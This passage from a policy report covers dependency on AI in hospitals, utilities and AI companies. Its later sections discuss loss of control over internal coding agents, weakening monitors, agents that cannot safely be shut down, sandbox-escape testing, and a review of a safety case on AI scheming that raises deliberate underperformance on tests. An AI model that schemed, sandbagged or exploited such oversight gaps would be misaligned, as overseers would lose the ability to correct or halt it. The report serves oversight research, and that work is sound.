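The records are another weak point. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* warns that software may recommend more fluid because the electronic record is incomplete, when a clinician at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. Links between products can also go wrong. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, a 2025 study of the NHS, reports that a code-mapping error in QRISK2, a heart disease risk calculator, meant that clinicians had to review seven years' worth of wrongly scored patients.

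The two safety cases can also become inconsistent with each other. The manufacturer may retrain the model without knowing that the hospital based its staffing on the workload the old version created. Or the hospital may replace its records system without telling the manufacturer. A contract that requires each to notify the other's clinical safety officer before such a change would prompt both to review their safety cases.

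### How many hospitals comply

The 2025 study's researchers also sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025 to find out how many products in use have both kinds of assurance. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports that 178 organisations supplied usable data, covering 14,747 installations of digital health products. About 70 per cent of these installations had no documented assurance under either standard. In the median organisation, only 25.6 per cent of products were fully assured.

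The figures cover every kind of digital product, so they don't show how carefully hospitals treat AI. A product without documents may also be safe. But a quarter of the organisations supplied no data, and those with poor records may have been less able to answer, so the true figures could be worse. Even a complete file would not prove that anyone had examined the hazards properly, as the Nimrod showed.

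The law may be part of the explanation. The NHS describes the standards as mandatory, but NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies only have to "have regard to" the current versions. Since July 2025 the law has allowed standards that organisations must comply with, and since February 2026 these can also bind software suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards.

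That revision is under way. In 11 focus groups in 2025, manufacturers, care providers and clinical safety officers all wanted to keep the requirements mandatory. They thought enforcement was too weak, and many supported stricter requirements for riskier products. They also asked for more attention to AI, complex interactions between systems, work across organisations and monitoring after installation. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England plans to publish a summary of the responses with its proposed approach.

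The request for monitoring may be the most important one for AI that gives advice, because a hospital can comply fully with DCB0160 on the day it installs the software, and its doctors may then slowly come to depend on the software.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of such a change comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and remove them. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

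Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. The centres switched it on for some days and off for others, so doctors still did part of their work without it. In the three months before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months or so afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI, or 22.4 per cent. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

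On days when the software was on, the rate was 25.3 per cent. A hospital that started measuring only after the introduction would therefore have concluded that AI raised detection from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent. With the earlier figure of 28.4 per cent, it would have had to ask whether AI had helped at all. (The difference between 28.4 and 25.3 per cent could be due to chance.)

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on the software become less attentive without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI assistance. But their study compares two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients doctors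 examined without AI were also slightly younger in the second period, and younger people have fewer adenomas.

The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and several other differences between patients. Zhou (2025), in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks they probably did not account for every difference. She also points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time doctors spent looking while they drew the camera back out. If doctors were hurrying through longer patient lists, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill.

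It is also unclear how much harm the decline did. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, at about 6 per 100 examinations. Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori called the study "hypothesis-generating" in a later reply to letters about it.

### Studies that found no loss of skill

Mori also took part in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in total, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

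| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Neither group's rate after using AI differed significantly from its rate before using it. But three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small change in that group.

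Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ from Poland's because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of attention may therefore be temporary. That would reassure a hospital that plans to abandon its software more than one that keeps using it and has an outage.

A Japanese study doesn't fit this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and found that detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, although doctors used AI throughout. Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the study covered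 one hospital and that the research team included developers of the software.

The Japanese data also give reason to doubt the measure itself. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a 2026 letter, reports that doctors working without AI found more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. It suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The researchers matched the two groups of patients on some characteristics, but the patients were not assigned at random, so this too needs further testing.

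The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weak. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of it among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. A hospital cannot assume that its doctors will either lose or keep their skills, so it has to measure them.

### What a hospital would have to measure

The hospital needs to record how its doctors perform unaided before the software arrives, because it cannot collect this later. After that, it has to keep switching the software off sometimes. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice without it, in routine work or in simulation.

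To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, a hospital needs about 825 unaided examinations from before the software was introduced and 825 from afterwards. A hospital that does 2,000 colonoscopies a year would take about two years to collect the second set if it switched the software off one day in five, or ten months if it did so every other day. One doctor who does 200 examinations a year, a fifth of them unaided, would need more than 20 years. Hospitals could pool their results to detect a general decline sooner, and test individual doctors on recorded examinations in which experts have already marked the growths.

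Days without AI could harm patients if the software improves detection. Randomised trials suggest that it does, but many studies of routine practice have found no benefit. Measuring withdrawal time would help the hospital tell whether a decline in detection came from lost skill or hurried work. Counting advanced adenomas and cancers separately would help it tell whether the decline was harmless or dangerous.

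If doctors accept most of the sepsis software's advice, it could mean either that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it. The 2022 study provides a way to tell. If the software recommends a hazardous decision in 1.9 per cent of cases, as the retrained AI Clinician did, and doctors accept 99 per cent of all its recommendations, they must be accepting at least 47 per cent of the hazardous ones. In a unit with 20 patients and 120 recommendations a day, doctors would accept at least one hazardous recommendation a day. The clinical safety officer should look at those cases individually, since a few may be justified. The hospital could also ask doctors to enter their own dose for a sample of patients before they see the recommendation, which would show whether their judgement is changing.

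Van de Sande and colleagues argue that it isn't necessarily harmful if doctors practise a task less because software does it well. It becomes unsafe when they can no longer cope with software that is missing, degraded or wrong. At the hospital with 2,000 colonoscopies a year, a week's outage affects about 40 patients, and a fall of 6 percentage points in detection would mean missed adenomas in two or three of them. Software that overlooks a growth could affect patients in any week of the year. The hospital should also count the adenomas that doctors find but the software has not marked. If that number falls while the software stays the same, the doctors may have stopped looking for themselves.

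## Energy and water: dependencies shared between operators

A water or power company can review its own AI controller thoroughly and still not know that its neighbours rely on the same supplier, model or data feed. Similarly, a hospital can measure how well its doctors work without AI, but it can't tell from its own records how many other hospitals would lose the same software on the same day.

### Five utilities and one supplier

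Suppose five neighbouring water utilities each use an AI tool that forecasts demand and sets the pumps to match. Each has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing its tool for several days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five lose their tools in the same year is

0.01⁵ = 0.0000000001

or one in ten billion. If they all buy from one supplier whose failure stops all five tools, the chance is 1 per cent, a hundred million times as high.

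As with any common cause of failure, a utility couldn't detect the shared risk from its own failure record, so someone has to compare the five utilities.

| Arrangement | At least one utility loses its tool in a year | All five do |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent tools | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| One supplier | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| Two suppliers, with three and two customers | 2.0% | 1 in 10,000 |
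| The same two suppliers, which both need a weather feed that fails once in a thousand years | 2.1% | about 1 in 900 |

When utilities all use the same supplier for their AI controllers, failures are rarer but affect every utility at once. Adding a second supplier makes a joint failure a hundred times less likely, but most of that improvement is lost when both suppliers rely on the same weather feed. To discover the shared feed, a utility would have to ask its supplier about the supplier's own suppliers.

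A joint failure is worse than five separate ones if the utilities share a fallback. Suppose each utility without its tool needs four extra people who can schedule pumps by hand, and the region has ten such contractors, enough for two utilities but not three. With independent tools, the chance that three or more utilities need the contractors in the same year is about one in 100,000, and the outages would probably fall in different weeks. With one supplier, there is a 1 per cent chance that all five utilities need a total of 20 people on the same morning. Each utility's emergency plan could name the same ten contractors, and a reviewer who read only one plan would find nothing wrong.

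Separate tools aren't always better. If the utilities built their own and each had a 5 per cent chance of losing its tool in a year, they would have five times as many outages as with the shared supplier, but the chance of a joint failure would be only about one in three million. Which arrangement is safer depends on how much worse a joint failure would be, and no utility can work that out alone.

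### The Safer Complex Systems framework

*Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) offers a vocabulary for problems of this kind. A University of York team wrote it for Engineering X, a collaboration founded by the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation. The framework covers both systems designed as a whole and "ad hoc" systems, which form when parts that seemed unrelated begin to affect each other. The five utilities are an ad hoc system, since nobody decided to link them and no cable runs between their control rooms.

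The framework has three layers. Governance covers laws, regulators and standards. Management covers the organisations that design, run and maintain a system, including their supply chains. The task and technical layer covers the equipment and the people who use it.

In each layer, analysts look for causes of complexity and their consequences. If unmanaged, these consequences can lead to a systemic failure, a failure of the whole that no single part explains. Controls can reduce the risk during design or operation. The framework also lists exacerbating factors that make control harder, such as organisations with few staff to spare.

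Suppose one utility's AI controller fills the reservoir when electricity is cheapest, using pumps that draw 4 megawatts. Its four neighbours use the same tool and price forecast, so all five start pumping at 2 a.m. Together they draw 20 megawatts from a substation that can spare 15. Every controller has correctly identified the cheapest hour, but the substation's protection cuts the supply and all the pumps stop.

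| Layer | Cause | Consequence | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Water and power have different regulators. | Neither regulator examines how the pumps affect the substation. | The regulators investigate incidents together and warn other regions. |
| Management | The supplier runs the forecast, the utilities run the pumps and a power company runs the substation. | The power company bears a risk it never agreed to. | The utilities have to tell the power company before they automate their pumps. |
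| Task and technical | Five controllers respond to the same price. | They all start at the same time. | The controllers start at different times, and staff practise running the pumps by hand. |

Staggering the start times would cost almost nothing, but someone first has to know that all five utilities use the same tool and draw on the same substation. McDermid and colleagues write that controls during operation are the only option for systems that nobody designed as a whole, and somebody has to notice that such a system has formed.

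When part of Britain's air traffic control system failed in December 2014, the backup replayed the stored inputs that had caused the first failure and failed in the same way. A utility that keeps a second copy of its forecasting tool as a backup could lose both copies in the same way.

The framework is only descriptive, as McDermid and colleagues acknowledge. It helps people from different industries describe a failure in the same terms, but it doesn't estimate how likely the failure is or identify which control would work best. The table above was also easy to fill in because the example stated who used which tool. In a real region, somebody would have to collect that information.

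### RAND Europe's monitoring project

RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* reports that knowledge is limited about where infrastructure operators use AI, how much they depend on it and whether they could recover if it failed. The existing evidence is scattered across industries. RAND Europe, a research institute, is working with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, on how to collect this information.

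The project examines energy and water in detail, and food and telecommunications more briefly. The researchers combine published material with interviews and surveys, and use scenarios to consider how the risks could develop. Their framework separates three dimensions of fragility, and they test it in workshops with operators, regulators and other specialists.

| Dimension | What it would record about the five utilities |
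|---|---|
| Extent of AI exposure | All five use a forecast to set their pumps. |
| Sources of fragility | They have one supplier, and their staff seldom schedule pumps by hand any more. |
| Maturity of measures to manage the risk | Each has an emergency plan that relies on the same ten contractors. |

It makes sense to assess how much a utility relies on AI separately from whether it can operate without it. A utility that relies heavily on AI but practices operating without it every month may be safer than one that uses AI for a single task its staff no longer know how to do by hand.

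Scores for individual operators could still miss a shared supplier. If each utility reported moderate exposure and a good emergency plan, the regional average would look reassuring even if they all relied on the same supplier. A survey therefore has to ask each operator to name its suppliers and the people it would call in an emergency. RAND Europe lists vendor concentration among the risks it is considering, so its framework may well include such questions. The project description sets out aims and methods but gives no findings on how many British operators share a supplier.

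### What CISA asks of each operator

Operators already have advice on what to ask their suppliers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in total. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps and valves.

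The guidance advises operators to require suppliers, by contract, to disclose which AI features their products contain. Suppliers should also explain where the models run and tell customers if they find that the AI can give bad advice or act inappropriately. Operators should ask whether the product works without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud, and should keep the ability to switch AI features off. If the five utilities had local copies of their forecasting tool, they could keep working through an outage at the supplier's data centre, although a faulty update could still stop all of them.

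The agencies want operators to be able to return every process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before they switch, and write the steps into their safety and emergency procedures. Staff need to keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine. The agencies add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

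For oversight, the guidance recommends that operators list their AI components and everything that relies on them, and log the components' inputs and outputs. It recommends particular caution where AI controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. In those cases, operators should add points at which a person has to step in.

The list of components could be the most useful item for finding shared dependencies. If somebody compared the five utilities' lists, they would find the same supplier on each. But the guidance addresses operators individually and doesn't recommend that anyone compare their lists. It does refer operators to a voluntary scheme for sharing information about AI incidents.

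The rest of the guidance is voluntary too. WaterISAC, the US water sector's information-sharing body, publicized it the next day in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), but a notice doesn't show who acts on the advice. The US government has had this difficulty before. In 2018, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, from the federal audit office GAO, reported that the agencies responsible for each sector lacked a full picture of who was using a voluntary security framework published four years earlier, which limited their ability to judge whether it worked.

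### Duties to notify and duties to recover

Binding rules may not ensure a working fallback either. *Beyond the IT Checklist* (Jablonski, Wells and colleagues, George Mason University, 2026) collected 292 US policy documents on critical infrastructure from 2000 to 2025 and sorted the obligations by content and by the stage of an incident they concern. Excluding broad strategic mandates, it counted 125 obligations for systems that control physical processes.

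| Stage | What the operator does | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Plans and prepares | 68 |
| Withstand | Keeps essential functions going | 46 |
| Recover | Restores the service | 8 |
| Adapt | Redesigns the system afterwards | 3 |

Seven of the eight recovery obligations cover notifying the authorities or coordinating the response, and the eighth covers keeping audit logs. None requires an operator to build a system that can reach a safe state when its digital controls are down. Under rules like these, a utility could report the loss of its forecasting tool on time and meet its recovery duties even if its reservoirs ran dry.

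The 46 obligations to withstand an incident look stronger, but 40 of them depend on an outside standard. Twenty-eight refer to a general standard for office computing, with rules on things like passwords and logs. The other 12 refer to an engineering standard for a field such as industrial control or shipping, and Jablonski and colleagues found that these standards do call for safe states. Whether an operator has to meet an engineering standard depends on its regulator.

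Such small counts are sensitive to the method. The researchers assigned each obligation to a single stage, so some requirements for a safe state appear under "withstand" when they could have counted as recovery. They coded the documents themselves and began with a chart of defence policies, which gives the military more weight than water companies. They counted requirements in federal documents, but state rules and actual practice may be stricter. The study is therefore better evidence of a gap in federal policy than of how well any water utility would cope.

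Notification has some value where operators share a supplier. If five utilities report a failure on the same morning and name the same company, the authority receiving the reports can see the connection. The reports would come too late to prevent that outage, but reports of a one-hour failure could lead to a review before a longer one.

The researchers' own proposals include tracing each digital control to the physical hazard it addresses, for example with STPA, and requiring an assurance case that shows how the system returns to a safe state. They also want mandatory non-digital fallbacks, with subsidies to offset their higher cost. A water utility, for example, could use a float switch that starts the pump when the reservoir is low. The switch would waste some electricity because it can't respond to prices, but it would work whatever happened to the supplier. A utility can install one without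 knowing what its neighbours have bought.

### What European law adds

According to *Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation* (2025), the European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive already requires operators that governments designate as critical to assess how far they depend on other critical operators and sectors, and how far those depend on them. A water utility would therefore have to consider its power company, but it might leave out a small software firm that no government has designated, even if half the country's utilities used the firm's forecasts.

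The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in managing road traffic, running critical digital infrastructure, or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, document how it works, make human oversight possible and report serious incidents. The operator must assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it performs. These duties apply from December 2027.

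The Act's definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure endangers people or property. A utility could argue that a demand forecast isn't one, but whether it qualifies may depend on what happens to the water supply without it. The provider must report incidents, which is useful because one provider may serve many operators and can tell whether they are all having the same problem.

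Suppliers also have duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, which *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) calls the first regulation to place binding cybersecurity obligations on companies that sell industrial controllers and their software in the EU. Most of these obligations apply from 11 December 2027, but suppliers have had to report vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. If a supplier fixes a weakness, all its customers benefit. But the law is about security, so it would do little to stop five secure controllers from overloading a substation.

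### Who could see the whole picture

Somebody would have to combine what the operators know. There are at least four candidates, each with something missing.

| Candidate | Advantage | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sector regulator | Can often require operators to provide information | Expertise in AI, a view of other sectors, and often any power over software suppliers |
| Government institute such as AISI | Understands AI and can study several sectors | Power to make operators answer or change anything |
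| Sector body such as WaterISAC | Has regular contact with operators, who may tell it things they would not tell a regulator | Power over its members, and a view of other sectors |
| Supplier | Knows who its customers are | Knowledge of their fallbacks, and a commercial reason to publicise the risk |

The supplier knows the most about which utilities share its tool, but it would be asking customers to worry about its own failure. A sector body could bring the utilities together, though members may hesitate to discuss their weaknesses with each other. NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, identified nine barriers to collaboration across sectors.

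Some evidence suggests that voluntary cooperation needs regulatory pressure to succeed. *An Improvised Patchwork*, an article on US partnerships between government and infrastructure companies, draws on interviews with more than 40 policymakers and senior managers. It found that the two main predictors of a partnership's success were regulatory pressure and the kind of cyber threat the company faced. The partnerships dealt with cyberattacks rather than AI, and interviews cannot establish cause and effect as an experiment could. Even so, the result counts against leaving the task entirely to a sector body.

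That makes the regulator the best candidate to collect the data, with an institute to help interpret it. Water and power usually have separate regulators, so the two would also have to compare their results. *Recommendations with corresponding justifications to policy and regulatory decision-makers/institutions* (Wells and Laskey, 2023) goes further and proposes cross-sector regulatory standards to reduce the risk that one failure sets off others.

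McDermid and colleagues suggest looking at how the financial sector handles a similar problem with stress tests, in which banks calculate how they would fare in the same imagined crisis. A water regulator could tell all five utilities to assume that their forecasting supplier is down for three days, and ask each what would stop working and whom it would call. If each needed four contractors, the regulator would find that the utilities need 20 in a region that has ten.

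It would then need the authority to act on the result, for example by requiring the utilities to train ten more people, install float switches, or keep at least one of the five on a different tool. McDermid and colleagues expect responsibility for acting on such findings to be hard to settle, because supply networks cross the boundaries between regulators and a decision in one place affects another. For example, a water regulator may have no power over the software company, whose data centre may be abroad.

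An attacker could also use the collected answers to learn which single company to target to disrupt five water supplies. CISA similarly warns about gathering operational data in one place. The regulator could keep the full list to itself and tell each utility only what it needs to know, such as that four others are counting on the same contractors.

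## AI agents inside the companies that build them

Unlike a water utility that buys its forecasting tool from a supplier, an AI company builds its own agents, uses them on its own systems and largely decides for itself whether they are safe. Its coding agents, which use a language model to write software and run commands, may work on the code the company uses to train, test and monitor its models.

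### A coding agent as a controller

A coding agent controls the company's software and the computers it runs on. Its commands are code edits and instructions to the machines, and its feedback comes from the files it reads and from test results. Other controllers are supposed to restrain it. Engineers set its tasks, reviewers approve its changes before they are merged into the shared code, and a safety team can shut it down.

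The company can come to depend on the agent for this restraint. Suppose an AI company has 50 engineers who each spend four hours a day reviewing changes, or 200 hours in total. When people wrote all the code, they submitted 400 changes a day, and each got 30 minutes of review. Coding agents raise the number to 1,600, which leaves seven and a half minutes each. The company therefore has a second copy of the model screen the changes and pass the 400 most doubtful ones to the engineers, who can again spend 30 minutes on each. No person reads the other 1,200.

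If the same model writes and reviews code but doesn't recognise a certain kind of security flaw, it may introduce the flaw and then miss it in review. The shared model is then a common cause of both failures.

OpenAI depends on its models for some of its checks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the closed environment where it trains models, to test whether the barriers hold. This is demanding, but it only exposes weaknesses that those models find and report.

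### Amazon's interruption in December 2025

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AI coding agent had been involved in an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's four sources described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December and linked it to Kiro, Amazon's own agent.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected one service, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless users configure it otherwise.

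An agent with more access than its task needs is a hazard regardless of who set the permissions, so for a hazard analysis it matters little whether this is called an AI error or a user error. As Amazon points out, a person or an ordinary program could also do damage with the same role, which is a reason to control the role more tightly for all of them.

Amazon added safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to the systems that customers use). The Stack pointed out that the company had not said who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. Peer review would add little if the reviewer asked the same agent whether a request looks safe.

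Separately, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The tool was still a controller, acting through a person on the basis of bad input. Amazon added that its systems had let the engineers' mistake spread further than it should have.

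Amazon's changes after March are less clear. Roytburg cites internal documents, reported by CNBC, in which a senior vice president wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes a temporary tightening. Amazon says it updated its internal guidance but denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. All these accounts come from the company, its internal documents or unnamed sources. No outside investigator has published findings on either episode, whereas Haddon-Cave did so for the Nimrod.

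### Three methods and a reconstructed laboratory

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., June 2026) applies three methods of safety analysis to a coding agent inside an AI company. The researchers had no access to a real company, so they reconstructed a typical one from public materials, such as the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reports on particular models, and Californian and European law.

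They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. This can happen without the system being hostile. The company in the example would come close if its engineers no longer knew what was in their own code.

| Method | What the analysts examine | A finding about the reconstructed company |
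|---|---|---|
| STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) | A description of how people intend to run the system | A named officer can widen a model's use, but nobody is named who can narrow it. |
| STPA | Commands, feedback and the ways a command can be unsafe | The safety team may shut the agent down after the damage is done. |
| FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) | Ordinary variation in everyday work | Several safeguards can weaken together without any of them failing. |

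Engineers use STECA early, when a system exists mainly on paper. They check whether each control loop is complete, whether each safety task has somebody responsible for it, and whether the controllers coordinate. AI companies don't publish a suitable description of their operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public sources. They noted about 50 places where it was incomplete or inconsistent.

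Most of these points at the management level concerned people the sources don't identify. The sources describe an executive who may authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. They also mention the ability to pause or restrict a model, but not who has it. Other loops had the same problem. For example, the sources describe software that limits which commands an agent can run, but not who keeps those limits up to date. The companies may well have assigned these jobs internally, but an outsider can't check. This matters most for duties that the law already imposes, such as California's requirement for quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use.

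For the STPA, the analysts modeled three controllers: the safety team, the software engineer and the agent. One of the unsafe commands they found is a late order from the safety team to shut down the agent. The team may see the problem but have to wait for approval, or the warning may sit in a queue. The study's baseline assumes that a person reviews a warning about 30 minutes after the agent finishes a session. At the fictional company, where 1,600 changes arrive in an eight-hour day, agents would submit another 100 during those 30 minutes.

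FRAM starts from the work people do when nothing has gone wrong. Analysts break the work into activities and record what each one needs, produces and is regulated by. They then ask what happens if several activities are at the least strict end of their normal range on the same day. Carlucci and colleagues divided the work into six activities, including writing code with the agent, merging it and monitoring the agent. One of the six, setting policies and permissions, regulates four of the others.

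If the policies slip, the safeguards weaken together. Managers grant exceptions to permissions and don't withdraw them. Staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Review requirements stay the same while the number of changes grows. Each decision is reasonable by itself. But suppose three independent checks each miss one harmful change in ten, so that one in a thousand gets past all three. If each check weakens until it misses three in ten, 27 in a thousand get through. A manager looking at one check would see that it still catches 70 per cent of harmful changes, while the company lets through 27 times as many as before.

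Another FRAM finding is that the agent's output can gradually become the standard for judging its work. The agent writes tests and documentation as well as code, and after some months reviewers and later agents use all three to decide what normal code looks like. A mistake the agent makes consistently can end up in the tests that should catch it.

### When the company cannot switch the agent off

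Of the study's eight hazards, the most relevant to dependency is that the way a company installs an agent "creates dependencies that prevent safe rollback or shutdown". Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the software.

Suppose the fictional company discovers the flaw that its model neither avoids when writing code nor notices when reviewing it. If the company switches the model off, it loses the system that writes most of its code and reviews all of it. Its engineers can still review 400 changes a day, at 30 minutes each. But they left 24,000 changes unread in the past month. Reading those would take 60 working days, or about three months, during which they could review nothing new. Rolling back the month's work would be quicker, unless customers already rely on it. Managers would be under great pressure to leave the model on and ask it to look for its own flaw.

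Shutting down an agent suddenly can also do harm. If the shutdown comes after the agent has deleted an old database but before it has finished writing the new one, the company is left with neither.

Carlucci and colleagues derive three constraints from the hazard. The company must not let such dependencies form. If one forms, the company must restore its ability to shut the agent down before the agent does more safety-relevant work. If the dependency has already caused losses, the company must stop the agent by other means, such as cutting its network connection or revoking its credentials, and redesign the installation before using it again.

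It is hard to know whether a company meets the first constraint. One way to find out is to switch the agents off for a day and see what stops, as a hospital can do with its colonoscopy software. The study's sources also mention falling back to a weaker model that the company trusts more. That could keep work going, but if the fallback is an older version of the same model, it may have the same flaw.

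### How far the findings go

The analysts describe their results as candidates for a company to check against its actual controls. FRAM works best when analysts can watch people at work, but these analysts had only documents describing how the work is supposed to go. They don't rank the hazards because they have no data on how often anything happens. FRAM also assumes that everyone is trying to do the job, so it can't show what a model would do if it deliberately worked against its safeguards.

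The researchers used language models for part of their analysis, which is a small case of the dependency they were studying. One model generated about 250 scenarios for the STPA, and another sorted them into about 30 types. The researchers checked the output but accept that using models this way can skew which scenarios get considered.

The study still lists useful figures to request from a company: how much of the agents' work it monitors, how long it takes to act on an alert, how many changes each reviewer has to check, and how many exceptions to permissions exist and how old they are. Because some of these figures could help an attacker, Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. The auditor would have to collect the data more than once, since a single reading would reveal little about slow drift.

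### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer doesn't share. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it could both act as stealthily as the most skilled humans and understand its own situation well enough to exploit it. It used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do both.

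Six people reviewed this argument for about a day a week over three months (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). The review came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the reviewers started and could comment on a draft near the end.

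The reviewers compared the case with what engineers in other safety-critical industries would expect.

| Expected | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| A definition of the system | It was unclear whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. |
| A description of the setting | "Internal deployment" could mean a few teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. |
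| A record of hazards, risks and safety requirements | DeepMind published none with the case, so the reviewers could not tell whether these existed. |
| An account of the remaining risk | DeepMind listed doubts about its own argument but did not estimate the risks or explain why they were acceptable. |
| Upkeep in operation | The case did not explain what behaviour would make it invalid. |

The last gap is serious because DeepMind and its competitors are trying to make their models more capable, whereas the operator of a nuclear fuel pond isn't trying to make the fuel hotter. A model that understands its situation better is often more useful, so the developers are working to remove one of the limits the safety case relies on.

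The reviewers also disputed the claim that severe harm takes great stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The CrowdStrike update of 2024 crashed 8.5 million computers. Neither incident required stealth, because one bad change went through a trusted channel. CrowdStrike is a much stronger example, since Knight's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind's case concerned deliberate action, but a scheming model with access to such a channel could presumably do as much damage as a careless engineer.

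The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on the test tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the dangerous abilities in actual use.

DeepMind's share of the blame depends on the document's purpose. The reviewers could not establish whether the company used it to decide on deployment or wrote it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. They praised its clarity and wrote that the gaps reflect the state of the field. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) likewise call the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

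The reviewers also weren't neutral about method. They used Assurance 2.0, which their colleague Robin Bloomfield helped create, and many of their criticisms are that DeepMind's argument breaks that method's rules. Two of them, Sean Fillingham and James Walpole, also worked on the laboratory study, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence that AI companies need systems engineering. But the criticism about missing definitions doesn't depend on the method, because a reader can't judge whether a system is safe without knowing what it is and who uses it.

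### A second team that argues against safety

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that reviewers write counter-cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a safety case does not justify deployment. They wrote three about Gemini:

- **Tests:** The results cannot show that a dangerous ability is absent, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately doing badly.
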